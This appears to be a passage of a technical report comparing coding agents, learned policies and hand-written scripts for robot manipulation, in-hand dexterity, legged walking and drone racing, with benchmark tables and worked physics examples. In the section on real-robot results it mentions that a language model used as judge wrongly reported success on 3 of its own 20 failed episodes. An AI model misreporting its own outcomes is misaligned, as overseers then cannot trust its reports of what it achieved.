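| GO-3 Nano Preview | agent directing a learned policy | 56.4 | 33.7 | 76.0 | 53.5 | 63.7 | 55.3 |
| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite | learned policy | 35.0 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 32.3 | 56.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, RoboDojo team's harness | agent | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
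| π0.5 | VLA | 6.9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| HexaShell | agent | 69.9 | 64.4 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 98.9 | 79.2 |
| HexaShell with task notes | agent | 85.0 | 77.8 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 98.9 | 79.2 |

The best agent scored about twice as high as WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, the best listed learned policy that works without an agent. But the result depends heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra reached 69.9% with HexaShell's tools, but with the RoboDojo team's harness it did worse than that learned policy and almost always failed the precision tasks. HexaShell's tools change both the information the model has about the scene and how easily it can write working code, so the 47-point difference combines the interface gap and the search gap.

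HexaShell's self-reported results come from 30 public episodes per task, while the official test uses 50 hidden episodes per task and seed. Gao and colleagues had an older system tested both ways. It solved 37% of public episodes and scored 46.9% in the official evaluation. These results don't suggest that the public layouts are easier, although the two figures are averaged differently.

On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, which system does best depends on the kind of task. The top leaderboard entry solved 86.5% of the short, single-skill tasks, compared with 65.6% for HexaShell without notes. On combinations of skills that were absent from the training tasks, HexaShell solved 61.0% and the leaderboard entry 45.2%. The VLA π0.5 solved 39.6% of the single-skill tasks and 1.2% of the new combinations. Learned policies seem to do best on short actions they have practised, and agents on new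 combinations of skills.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and, according to Wei and colleagues, reported an average success rate of 64.9% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks in internal runs, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. One can't rank Fable 5.2 against the leaderboard without knowing what tools it had, because GPT-6 Astra's score tripled with a change of harness. If both Claude models used the same tools, the 37-point improvement came from a better model writing better code, so search gap accounted for at least 37 points of Fable 5.1's loss.

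Earlier tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team show the same trend on a broader set of robots. A composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. On a good run, a general-purpose model could walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. The models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

### Results on real robots

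Gao and colleagues also ran HexaShell on real two-armed robots, where it succeeded in 76 of 90 episodes, 10 for each of nine tasks. It succeeded in every episode of shuffling blocks, sorting them by a spoken-style instruction, and covering three blocks with cups then uncovering them. It sorted pens from plush toys in 7 of 10 episodes and took a papaya out of a plate in only 5.

On these robots, the language model (GPT-6.1 Terra) read pixel coordinates from the images without SAM 3, and a depth camera turned them into positions. Tabletop tasks like these therefore don't require a separate segmentation network if the language model can locate points in images accurately enough.

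The count of 76 is less certain than a simulator's score because the real tasks had no automatic checker, so a second language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged every episode. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the same model had wrongly reported success in 3 of its own 20 failures. No VLA was run on the same robots, so the simulated comparisons remain the main evidence about how agents and VLAs compare.

### Waiting for the next line of code

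A finished program runs very quickly. Ahmed and colleagues measured 11.4 microseconds per decision for their Atari programs, compared with 76.5 for a neural policy and 1.29 seconds for a language model that chooses each action. An agent that writes code during the task must call the language model again for every revision. In Naouali and colleagues' system, one rewrite took a median of 18.8 seconds and an episode needed about ten, so the robot spent roughly three minutes waiting. In Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's median attempt lasted 477 seconds, the shortest of the nine combinations. Opus 5 with the standard harness needed about 20 minutes.

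The simulated success rates don't include this cost. In HexaShell, the simulator pauses while the model thinks, and only the robot's motion counts toward the step limit. In one RoboDojo memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of view, and the robot must later pick a matching object from the belt. HexaShell solved 98.9% of the memory tasks, but the belt stopped whenever the model was thinking. In a factory, the objects would have kept moving past. The real robots could wait for the model because they were handling blocks on a table, which don't move.

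A script written in advance avoids this delay because only the perception module and the motion planner run during the task. The speed penalty therefore applies to agents that write code during the task, not to readable programs in general.

### Whether an agent's code counts as a readable program

An agent such as HexaShell writes readable Python, but people can read it only while the robot runs it or afterwards. A language model with a vast number of weights determines the robot's next move. Someone checking the controller before switching on the robot can read the perception code, the motion functions and the instructions to the model, but not the program that will run. Under this report's definition, such a system is a neural policy that acts through code.

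One way to get a fixed program is to keep the code the agent wrote. Gao and colleagues tried something close to this before HexaShell. An optimising agent wrote and repaired special tools for each RoboDojo task over 769 rounds, and the team then froze them. The tools came to about 78,000 lines of Python, which nobody could read as a whole. A language model still chose which tool to call, and the frozen tools passed only 36% of the episodes on which the agent had developed them. In seven tasks, the tools contained object sizes copied from the development scenes.

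At the opposite extreme, HexaShell's task notes are each about a page of plain text, which an analysis agent drafts from earlier runs and a person reviews. The note for plugging a charger into a power strip includes instructions to hold the charger level, stop at a given distance above the strip, and not let go before then. With this note, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 episodes, up from 9. People can read and correct the notes, but the model may interpret them in ways people don't expect, so reading a note gives less assurance than reading a program.

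In the strict sense, only scripts written in advance count as readable controllers. These are the human-written scripts (88.5%), the trained Qwen model's scripts, and the single functions in Naouali and colleagues' test (3.5%). None of these studies compared such scripts with a VLA on the same tasks, so the performance lost by requiring readable programs for camera-based manipulation remains unmeasured.

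### How much of the loss comes from the interface

The interface gap still has an upper bound. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so if any policy reaches a success rate of p% through an interface, the gap is at most 100 − p points. For the seven tasks of Fu and colleagues, the human scripts limit the gap to 11.5 points. That limit includes losses from imperfect perception and from everything the summary leaves out, and it holds even though the scripts were surely not perfect. Where the language models scored below the human scripts, the additional loss came from the search for a good script.

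HexaShell's results give similar bounds for its own interface: 15 points on RoboDojo, 14 on RoboCasa365 and 3 on LIBERO-PRO, all with task notes. This interface is wider than a fixed script's, because the language model also looks at the camera images. The bounds show that a VLA has little to gain on these benchmarks over a good set of perception and motion functions combined with a model that can interpret images. A fixed script with the functions alone might not do as well.

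Some of HexaShell's failures on RoboDojo also came from missing knowledge rather than missing information. The notes raised its score by 15 points, and the interface can't explain that gain because HexaShell had the same cameras and functions with and without them. Without the notes, the agent could locate and carry the charger but didn't know how to insert it.

So on these tasks, the interface accounts for a minor part of the loss, and most of it comes from code that makes poor use of the available information. But the benchmarks favour that conclusion, because they mostly involve rigid objects that a centre, a size and an angle describe well, in scenes that stay still until the robot acts. A crumpled shirt has no useful bounding box, and a list of positions doesn't show that a heavy tool will rotate between the fingertips as the arm lifts it. Slipping objects are now HexaShell's most common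 cause of failure.

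## Contact and in-hand manipulation

An object slips when the sideways force on a fingertip exceeds μN, where N is the force with which the finger presses and μ is the friction coefficient of the two surfaces. A 200-gram mug weighs about 2 newtons, so each finger of a two-finger gripper must support 1 newton. Each finger must press with at least 2 newtons if the mug is dry and μ is 0.5, or 4 newtons if it is wet and μ is 0.25. A script that always presses with 3 newtons lifts the dry mug and drops the wet one. A camera can't measure μ directly, and a list of objects and positions doesn't include it.

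### Contact modes

At any moment, a fingertip and an object are apart, touching without slipping, or sliding against each other. A contact mode is one combination of these states across all the places where the robot and the object could touch. With n such places there are up to 3^n modes, or 6,561 for eight places. Geometry rules out many of them, but the number still grows quickly with n. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022) states that turning an object in a robot hand can involve trillions of modes. Twenty-six possible contacts are enough to reach that number, and a hand can touch a cube with its fingertips, the sides of its fingers and its palm. A plan also has to pass through the modes in some order, and eight contacts over ten steps allow up to about 10^38 sequences.

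Forces jump when the contact mode changes. Suppose a fingertip presses down on a box with 5 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5. If the fingertip slides left or right, it drags the box in the same direction with 2.5 newtons. While it sticks, the friction force can be anything between 2.5 newtons to the left and 2.5 newtons to the right. If the fingertip is a millimetre too high to touch the box, there is no force.

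These jumps also hamper automatic search. *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* (Suh, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ball that hovers just above a box and has to move the box sideways. Small sideways movements of the ball do nothing to the box, so a method that improves a plan in small steps gets no indication of which change would help. The ball has to move down, press on the box and then drag it.

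Contact makes good programs hard to find, but they aren't necessarily long, because a single command may work in many contact modes.

### Peg insertion

Putting a peg into a tight hole is the standard example. Suppose a camera locates the hole to within 3 mm, but the peg has only 0.1 mm of clearance on each side. An arm that moves rigidly to the estimated position will usually press the peg onto the surface beside the hole.

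Engineers deal with this by making the arm compliant, which means that it gives way like a spring:

force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

The spring can be a physical part or a control law that makes the motors behave like one (impedance control). If the peg has entered the hole but is still 0.5 mm off-centre, a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre presses it against the wall with 10 newtons. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, the wall then resists the insertion with 3 newtons of friction. At 1 newton per millimetre, the friction is only 0.15 newtons, and the wall pushes the peg into line.

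With a force sensor in the wrist, a short script can do the whole job. This one is an illustration with invented numbers:

```
move the peg to 5 mm above the estimated hole
lower it until the upward force reaches 5 N
keep pressing with 5 N and move in a widening spiral, up to 3 mm out
    if the peg drops by more than 1 mm: leave the spiral
    if the spiral ends first: lift the peg, look again, start over
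make the arm soft sideways
press down with 15 N until the peg stops moving
report success if it is at full depth
```

The spiral must pass close enough to the centre of the hole for the peg to drop in. A spiral that covers a circle of radius R with rings a distance p apart is about πR²/p long. If R is 3 mm and the hole has a bevelled edge that catches the peg from 0.5 mm away, the rings can be 1 mm apart and the path is 28 mm long, which takes about three seconds at 10 mm per second. Without the bevel, the rings can be only 0.2 mm apart. The path is then 141 mm long, and the arm must also move more slowly so that the peg doesn't skate over the hole.

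During the insertion, the peg may touch the rim at one point, lean against one wall or touch two walls at once. The script has no rules for these cases because pressing gently downwards is the right action in all of them. The force sensor provides information that the camera lacks, such as the exact height of the surface. Pressing down is not always enough, however, because a plug with pins must also be turned to the right angle, and a tilted peg can wedge between opposite walls.

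Coding agents may lack the tools to write a script that controls force or stiffness. Fu and colleagues compared language models with human programmers on seven tasks, including peg insertion. The scripts in that study move the arm through motion planners and inverse-kinematics solvers, which work out where the joints should go but not how hard the hand should press. The tools in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark do report contact and stop a motion that keeps stalling. Where a program can't set a stiffness or a force, some of the performance loss on contact tasks comes from the interface rather than from requiring readable code.

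### The shortest program for a skill

In peg insertion, the gripper holds the peg firmly throughout. Turning an object within the hand is harder because some fingers must let go and regrip while the others keep the object from falling. Engineers call this finger gaiting.

One way to ask whether a readable program can do it is to define the description length of a skill:

D(τ) = length of the shortest program whose success rate is at least τ

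D(τ) is the smallest readability budget at which the best program reaches τ. The definition only makes sense for a particular hand, a particular set of objects and a fixed list of functions that the program may call. If the list weren't fixed, the shortest program would be a single call to a function that turns the cube.

A working program of 200 numbers proves that the description length is at most 200 numbers, but failing to find a program does not prove that none exists. On the hopper task in ControlHarbor, only one of nine sessions produced a program that matched the network, so Wei and colleagues might have missed it if they had stopped after eight. Proving that no short program exists would require ruling out every candidate. There are 10^200 texts of 100 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols, and each one that runs would need many trials.

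A trained network is itself a program, so its size is an upper bound on the size of program needed for the skill it performs, but that bound is usually far above any readability limit. Results from learned controllers therefore show which skills are possible on a given hand, but not that those skills need a network.

### Learned in-hand manipulation

The best-known case for networks is OpenAI's Dactyl project, which used reinforcement learning to teach a five-fingered hand to turn a cube. The project began with a plain cube in 2018 and moved on in 2019 to a Rubik's cube, whose faces also rotate. The hand walked its fingers around the cube, pivoted it and used gravity. In *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022) still called this the state of the art. But they thought OpenAI had in some sense attempted something much harder than necessary, because it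 relied on domain randomisation and did not let clever hardware handle part of the contact.

Learned controllers have since handled more kinds of objects with fewer sensors. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a controller called HORA rotates dozens of real objects about the vertical axis using only the hand's own joint readings, after training only on simulated cylinders. Another learned to spin more than ten pen-like objects from simulation and fewer than 50 real examples. Others use two hands to twist the lids off bottles that were not in their training.

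Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how such training works in *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design*, using the Allegro hand, a common research hand with four fingers and 16 motors.

1. A teacher network learns to rotate simulated cylinders. It receives the joint readings and also facts that only the simulator knows, such as properties of the object.
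2. A student network learns to estimate those hidden facts from a short history of joint readings. For example, a finger that stops early has probably met a thick object.
3. The student controls the real hand without any further training. Twenty times a second, it outputs a target angle for each of the 16 joints.

During training, the simulated palm gradually tilts further, until it can face any direction. Chen and colleagues then tested the student with a cylinder, a cuboid and a ball at four palm angles, from facing up to facing down.

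Chen and colleagues also included a human-readable formula for grasp quality in the reward. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix GGᵀ, where G describes how forces at the fingertips combine into a push or twist on the object. A small value means the grasp is weak against disturbances in some direction. They report that this term and specially curved fingertips significantly improved rotation and stability. The formula guides only the training, so the finished controller is still a network.

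Success rates for learned in-hand rotation are hard to compare because each group counts a different result as success. In *WM-Craftnet* (2026), a trial on the real hand succeeds if the object turns more than half a revolution in 20 seconds. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a cube has to turn at least 85 degrees. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), the hand turns a cube in steps of 90 degrees about one axis, because its fingers have too few joints to turn it about the others.

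Some recent results for learned policies are also quite weak. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tested a learned policy for turning a cube on a real LEAP Hand, with each trial lasting until the cube fell off. Over ten trials, the scores ranged from 0 to 6 and averaged 2.0, far below the results in simulation, even though the researchers had measured the real hardware and used domain randomisation. A policy trained on several hands at once averaged 1.1 and scored zero in six of the ten trials. In *DexMani* (2026), learned twisting skills had a low success rate on a real faucet of a type not included in training.

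The hand can matter more than the controller. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), an evolutionary search designed a two-fingered hand along with its learned policy. In the real world, the hand turned unseen objects weighing 16 to 687 grams at an average of 1.39 radians per second, or one revolution every four and a half seconds. A human-like hand trained the same way turned none of them. A policy made for one hand may also need retraining for another. For *AURORA* (2026), researchers had to retrain an Allegro hand rotation policy in simulation before using it on a LEAP Hand.

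HORA suggests that a program for these skills wouldn't have to be long, even though it would need to cope with many shapes, weights and palm angles. If training on cylinders is enough for dozens of real objects, the skill can't consist of a separate method for each shape. A short program might manage with a few estimates, such as the object's width, calculated from the finger angles at first contact. The studies above don't test whether it would.

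### Scripted motions on a soft hand

Bhatt and colleagues manually programmed in-hand manipulation on the RBO Hand 3, a robot hand with 16 separately controlled actuators and five soft fingers that bend under air pressure. The researchers watched how they turned a cube in their own hands, copied the motion with the sliders of a music mixing board, and saved the air levels at each stage. A computer replays the skill by moving the robot hand smoothly from one saved posture to the next, without sensors, a model of the object or learning.

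The main skill turns a cube by 90 degrees and shifts it back to its starting place. It consists of 13 saved postures with 16 air levels each, so describing it for this hand takes at most 208 numbers, plus the timing. A reader can follow what the postures do.

1. The little finger rises and keeps the cube near the middle and ring fingers.
2. The thumb and ring finger clamp the cube from opposite sides.
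3. The ring finger curls while the thumb uncurls, which spins the cube quickly. Both fingers end up as walls that stop it after a quarter turn.
4. The thumb pushes the cube against the ring finger, which straightens it.
5. The remaining postures push the cube one finger's width to the left, back to where it began.

The cube may start in many positions, but the fingers push it into a much smaller region. Robotics researchers call such a motion a funnel. A second funnel can follow the first if it works from every position in which the first may leave the object. Each cycle leaves the cube where the next cycle can start, so the hand can repeat the skill without observing the cube.

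In one demonstration, the hand spun a Rubik's cube 140 times before dropping it. If that run was typical, the skill fails in at most about 2% of spins (at 95% confidence), so no other policy could improve the success rate per spin by more than about two percentage points. If the researchers picked their best run, the failure rate could be higher. The same 13 postures worked on seven objects, including cubes of several sizes, a cuboid and a cylinder, and the hand could run through them in less than a second or more than a minute. In 33 tracked trials, a 4.5 cm cube could start anywhere within an area of about 3.5 by 4.5 cm.

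Bhatt and colleagues added three more skills, and together these can bring any face of the cube to the top in any orientation. They count about 33 postures in the full set, or roughly 530 numbers. A cycle of four skills worked 54 times in a row.

The script fails on spheres and pyramids, on objects too large or too small for the thumb to get behind, and on objects heavy enough to bend the fingers. It turns a cube by quarter turns and can't stop at an arbitrary angle. The cube also rests on top of the fingers, so the hand doesn't have to grip it all the time.

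The hand's soft silicone provides much of the control. Bhatt and colleagues had the hand twist a wooden ring between thumb and index finger. The computer stopped changing the air levels after half a second, but the ring kept turning well after that, and the index finger followed it only because it was springy. The 208 numbers are therefore a bound for this hand, and we can infer little from them about a rigid one. They are also less readable than they look, because nobody can predict from an air level how a soft finger will bend around a cube, so an engineer has to test any change.

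The 2024 *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* describes the same tradeoff. Hands with springy joints adapt to objects of unknown size and shape and hold them stably without touch sensors, but they are hard to model precisely. The choice of controller still matters with a soft hand. In *KineSoft* (2025), a learned policy that tracked the shape of the soft fingers unscrewed a bottle in 17 of 20 trials, while a policy that learned from the same demonstrations but tracked the strain in the fingers never succeeded.

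### Planning through smoothed contact

On a rigid hand, a planner can work out the finger motions from a model of the physics. Such planners used to fail at contact, and Pang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning copes with it because random trial and error averages over the contact modes.

Suppose a finger is 1 mm away from a cube. Moving it 0.1 mm toward the cube has no effect, so the planner can't detect that moving closer would help. The planner can instead average over many versions of this situation, in which the finger's position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 mm. In 16% of them, the finger already touches the cube, so moving it 0.1 mm in the same direction moves the cube by about 0.016 mm on average. The planner can use this average effect to choose which way to move the finger.

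Reinforcement learning does this averaging by trying random actions. Pang and colleagues showed that, for simple systems, a formula can produce the same averaging by letting bodies push on each other slightly before they touch. In their tests, the formula was usually two to three times as fast as random sampling. On a task where an Allegro hand turned a ball, the planner's best score averaged 5.8 with the formula and 44.7 with exact contact physics, where lower is better.

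Their full planner grows a tree of positions that the object can reach. It picks a target, finds the position in the tree from which that target is easiest to reach according to the smoothed model, and computes one finger movement towards the target. It then uses the unsmoothed model to calculate where the object ends up, and adds that position to the tree. Plans for four tasks with the Allegro hand took between 12 and 117 seconds, compared with hours or days of training for reinforcement learning.

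These plans often failed when the hand followed them without feedback. In a more accurate simulator, the fingers missed door handles, dropped plates and let the ball roll away. Pang and colleagues tried only one task on real hardware, rotating a bucket with two large robot arms.

Suh and colleagues moved the method to a real Allegro hand. They limited each step to the region where the smoothed model can be trusted, and required the predicted contact forces to be physically possible, so that a finger can push but not pull. The hand carries out one or two seconds of the plan and lets the cube settle, then the controller plans again, which is a form of model predictive control.

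In the planner's own simplified physics, a 6 cm cube ended up on average 2.2 mm and 0.6 degrees from its goal. On the real hand, over 50 goals, the errors were 18 mm and 15 degrees with replanning, and 14 mm and 19 degrees without it. Suh and colleagues write that replanning clearly helps, but on the real hand it improved the angle by only about four degrees and made the position slightly worse. Most of the error must come from the difference between the simplified physics and the real hand. The researchers report that the fingers sometimes lose contact with the cube, for reasons they don't fully understand.

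Longer tasks used a map of grasps connected by short plans. A cube looks the same in 24 orientations, so five grasps and three basic turns are enough to reach all of them. Building the map took less than ten minutes on a laptop. The real hand then made 150 moves in a row and stopped only because it overheated.

The five grasps amount to only 80 joint angles, but the controller also needs a geometric model of the hand, the contact equations and an optimiser. Like other model predictive controllers, it is readable only in the weaker sense that an engineer can check its parts. The planner needs to know exactly where the cube is. Suh and colleagues put small lights inside the cube and tracked them with a motion-capture system, which a household robot would not have.

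### Coding agents and robot hands

The coding-agent benchmarks on manipulation provide little evidence about in-hand manipulation. None of Fu and colleagues' seven core tasks involves turning an object within the fingers, and neither do the kinds of task that Lyu and colleagues list. The interface in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark only lets a program set the position of the robot's hand and open or close a gripper, so no program could move individual fingers around an object, whichever language model wrote it.

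An agent could plausibly try Bhatt and colleagues' method of writing a list of postures, testing it and adjusting the numbers. It could practise with a rigid hand in a simulator, but a good simulator of a soft hand is hard to build, so it would have to practise on the real one. The quarter-turn skill takes about 11 seconds, so 1,000 attempts would take around three hours, plus the time someone spends picking up the cube.

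### Which skills have short programs

| Study | Hand | Controller | Objects | Sensing during the motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | soft, five fingers | 13 stored postures | seven, mostly blocks | none | 140 quarter turns in one run |
| Suh and colleagues | rigid, four fingers | planner with a physics model | one cube | motion capture | average error of 18 mm and 15°; 150 moves in a row |
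| *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* | two fingers, evolved | network | varied, 16 to 687 g | no direct reading of the object's position | 1.39 radians per second |
| *KineSoft* | soft | network | a bottle cap | shape of the fingers | 85% of 20 trials |

None of these studies compared a program with a network on the same hand and object. Bhatt and colleagues trained no network for their soft hand. Suh and colleagues compared their planner with reinforcement learning only on computing time. Chen and colleagues also used an Allegro hand, but their network had to keep an object turning by feel, while Suh and colleagues' planner had to bring a cube to a chosen position using motion capture. *DexSim2Real* tested several methods on one Allegro hand, including one built on ready-made motions with adjustable parameters, but that method was also trained with reinforcement learning.

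The same training produced opposite results on the evolved hand and the human-like hand, so comparing results across hands would be misleading. The performance lost by restricting in-hand manipulation to readable programs is therefore unmeasured, but the evidence shows which skills a short program can already perform.

Networks have so far worked with a wider variety of objects than scripts have. The scripted quarter turn tolerates a twofold variation in size and weight, while the network controlling the evolved hand handled a 43-fold variation in weight. Nobody has shown that a script couldn't do the same on a suitable hand, but the existing script fails on shapes as simple as a ball.

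Neither side is clearly more precise. The script is repeatable but can only make quarter turns. The planner accepts any goal but misses it by 15 degrees on average, which would be far too much for fitting a part. The learned controllers mostly keep an object rotating, and they are tested on speed or the amount of rotation rather than on stopping at an exact angle.

How much feedback a skill needs depends largely on gravity. When the object rests on the palm or fingers, the hand can let go and take a new grip, and a fixed sequence of postures may be enough. Pang and colleagues' planner also relies on this support, since it assumes that the object stays put while the fingers move. When the palm faces down, the hand risks dropping the object every time it changes grip. Chen and colleagues trained their network for that case, which none of the scripts or planners described here attempt.

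A compliant hand allows a shorter program because it absorbs errors that the program would otherwise have to correct. A rigid hand with spring-like joint control gets some of this benefit, which may be why the Allegro hand's plans worked nearly as well on the real hand without replanning. The most informative missing experiment would compare a tuned list of postures with a trained network on that hand, using the same objects, first with the palm facing up and then with it facing down.

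## Legged locomotion and drone racing

On real machines, neural controllers have outperformed engineered ones most clearly on walking robots and racing drones. The controllers they beat were long software stacks, readable in the sense that an engineer could check each model, cost function and limit. None was a short program like the three-line cart-pole rule or an oscillator with 19 parameters, so these results don't directly measure how much performance would be lost by using a short program.

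### How engineers make a robot walk

A walking robot can move its body only by pushing on the ground with its feet, which cannot pull on it. Engineers usually divide this control problem into layers.

1. A gait schedule sets which feet are on the ground at each moment. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs alternate.
2. A foot placement rule chooses where each swinging foot will land.
3. An optimiser with a simplified model of the body chooses how hard each standing foot should push.
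4. A last calculation uses the geometry of the legs to turn these forces into motor torques.

A separate program estimates the body's speed and tilt from the joint and motion sensors. The foot placement rule can be a single line:

```
landing point = hip position + v*T/2 + k*(v - v_wanted)
```

Here v is the body's speed and T is how long the foot stays on the ground. Suppose, using invented numbers, that T is 0.3 seconds, k is 0.1 seconds and the robot should walk at 1 metre per second. At that speed, the foot lands 15 cm ahead of the hip. The body then spends half of the step behind the foot, which slows it, and half in front, which speeds it up by the same amount. If someone shoves the robot to 1.5 metres per second, the foot lands 27.5 cm ahead. That is 5 cm further than a steady walk at the new speed needs, so the braking lasts longer than the pushing and the robot slows down.

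The optimiser in the third layer is usually model predictive control. It treats the robot as one rigid block on weightless legs, so mass times acceleration equals the sum of the foot forces minus the weight, with a similar equation for rotation. Several times a stride, it searches for the foot forces over the next fraction of a second that keep the block closest to the desired motion. Friction limits those forces. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 30 kg robot can push itself sideways with at most about 147 newtons, so the controller will not plan a sideways acceleration above 4.9 metres per second squared.

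*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) lists the controllers of the humanoid Atlas and MIT's four-legged Cheetah 3 among the successes of optimal control, the family of methods that includes model predictive control and the linear quadratic regulator.

The stack depends on each foot landing about where and when it is scheduled to, which often doesn't happen on mud, loose stones or a hidden step. Engineers therefore add special cases for a foot that lands early or late, slips, or catches on something. Each rule is easy to read, but the rules interact, and the list grows with every new kind of ground. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues gave this growing complexity as a reason to replace the stack in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020).

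### The ANYmal series

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) replaced its hand-engineered walking controller with neural networks trained in simulation. Separate networks handled following speed commands, running fast and getting up after a fall.

1. Model the robot's rigid links with known physics.
2. Record how the real motors respond, and train a small network (the "actuator net") to predict the torque that follows a command.
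3. Train the walking policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator that combines the two models.
4. Run the policy on the real robot.

The policy observes the body's height, speed and turning rate, the joints' positions and speeds, a short history of the joints, and its last action. It outputs a target position for each joint, and the motors pull the joint toward that target like a soft spring. A person sets the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate.

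The actuator net addresses the problem Raffin and colleagues had with their cat-sized robot, whose real motors couldn't follow a network's jerky commands. With the actuator net, ANYmal ran at about 1.5 metres per second, a quarter faster than its previous best of 1.2. It also followed speed commands accurately and efficiently and got up from awkward positions.

However, an engineer could tune a foot placement rule in the same simulator, so some of the 2019 gain may have come from the better motor model rather than the network that used it.

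Lee and colleagues' 2020 controller walked without vision, using only the robot's joint and motion sensors. It was trained in simulation on rigid ground, yet the real robot crossed mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. It also walked through four hour-long missions of an underground robotics competition without a locomotion failure. Miki, Lee and colleagues added a map of the terrain ahead in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). The network learned when to use the map and when to rely on the joint and motion sensors instead, because the map can be wrong, for example when deep snow looks like solid ground. The robot finished a 2.2 km alpine hike with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggested for a person.

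The hike shows what the learned controller could do, but not how much worse an engineered stack would have done on the same path, because none was tested there.

Later robots operated closer to the limits of their motors. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) combines three learned modules, including a set of movement skills and a navigation module that picks a skill at every step. The robot climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high with its motors at maximum torque. An engineered stack can also use full torque, but it has to predict when the body, knees and feet will touch the platform. The number of possible contact combinations grows very quickly, as it does in in-hand manipulation, and this makes the motion hard to plan.

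### Walking robots on sale

Commercial robot makers have adopted learned walking, though some have kept parts of their engineered controllers. In 2024 Boston Dynamics described a new controller for Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. The earlier version solved many predictive-control problems in parallel, each with a different reference motion, and carried out the solution with the best score. In the newer version, a trained network proposes the reference motion, and the predictive controller still calculates the forces. In 2025 the humanoid makers Figure and Agility Robotics each described networks trained in simulation that keep their robots walking or balanced. These announcements show that companies trust learned controllers enough to ship or demonstrate them, but the announcements are not controlled comparisons.

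### Planning a path and then tracking it

In a drone race, a small four-propeller aircraft must fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible. The ideal controller would find the fastest flight through all the remaining gates at every moment, given the drone's physics and thrust limits. According to Song and colleagues, solving this problem with a full model of the drone takes hours. Engineers therefore solve it before the race and give the drone a simpler task that it can solve in flight.

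Song and colleagues compared three such tasks.

- **Trajectory tracking.** The drone follows a timetable that specifies its position, speed and orientation at every moment. Model predictive control minimises the weighted squared distance from the timetable.
- **Contouring control.** The drone follows a path without a timetable. The controller maximises progress along the path, minus penalties for straying from it and for turning quickly.
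- **Gate progress.** There is no path. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning earns a reward at each step for how much closer it gets to the next gate:

```
reward = old distance to gate - new distance to gate - 0.01 * turning rate
```

The network loses 10 points for a crash and gains 10 for finishing. Apart from the turning penalty, the rewards for one leg of the course add up to the length of that leg, whatever route the drone takes. Flying faster increases the total reward because the drone passes more gates in an episode and because later rewards count for less.

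The engineered controllers and the network all used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in that model, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
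| Realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when the model was nearly right, but it failed completely when the model was wrong. A time-optimal plan uses nearly all of the available thrust throughout, so it leaves almost none for corrections. If the plan includes a full-thrust turn with a radius of 5 metres and a sagging battery reduces the thrust by 10%, the tightest turn the drone can make at the same speed has a radius of roughly 5.6 metres. The drone drifts wide and falls behind the timetable, and the tracker then commands more thrust than the drone can produce.

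Engineers can avoid these crashes by planning with less thrust than the drone can deliver. An earlier team did so on the same track and completed every flight, but took 6.12 seconds per lap. Contouring control with cautious settings took 5.8 seconds. These laps are 14% and 8% longer than the network's 5.35 seconds, and they are a fairer measure of what the engineered stack lost than its crashes. The comparison still slightly favors the network, because it leaves out the 15% of real flights that the network failed.

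### Swift against the champions

These flights relied on a motion-capture system that gave the drone its exact position, information no human pilot has. Swift, the system in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), flew without motion capture, using only a camera, a motion sensor and an onboard computer.

Swift combines learned and engineered parts. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, and geometry code calculates the drone's position from those corners and a map of the track. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements, combines this position with a running estimate of the drone's motion. The control policy receives 31 numbers describing the drone's state, the next gate and the last action. It outputs the total thrust and three turning rates, as a human pilot does with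 the control sticks. Ordinary feedback formulas in the drone's firmware then set the speed of each motor.

Three champions had a week to practise on the track, which had seven gates and was 75 metres long. Each race lasted three laps.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP International Open champion | 7 | 4 |
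| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier than the human pilots on average, and turned more tightly.

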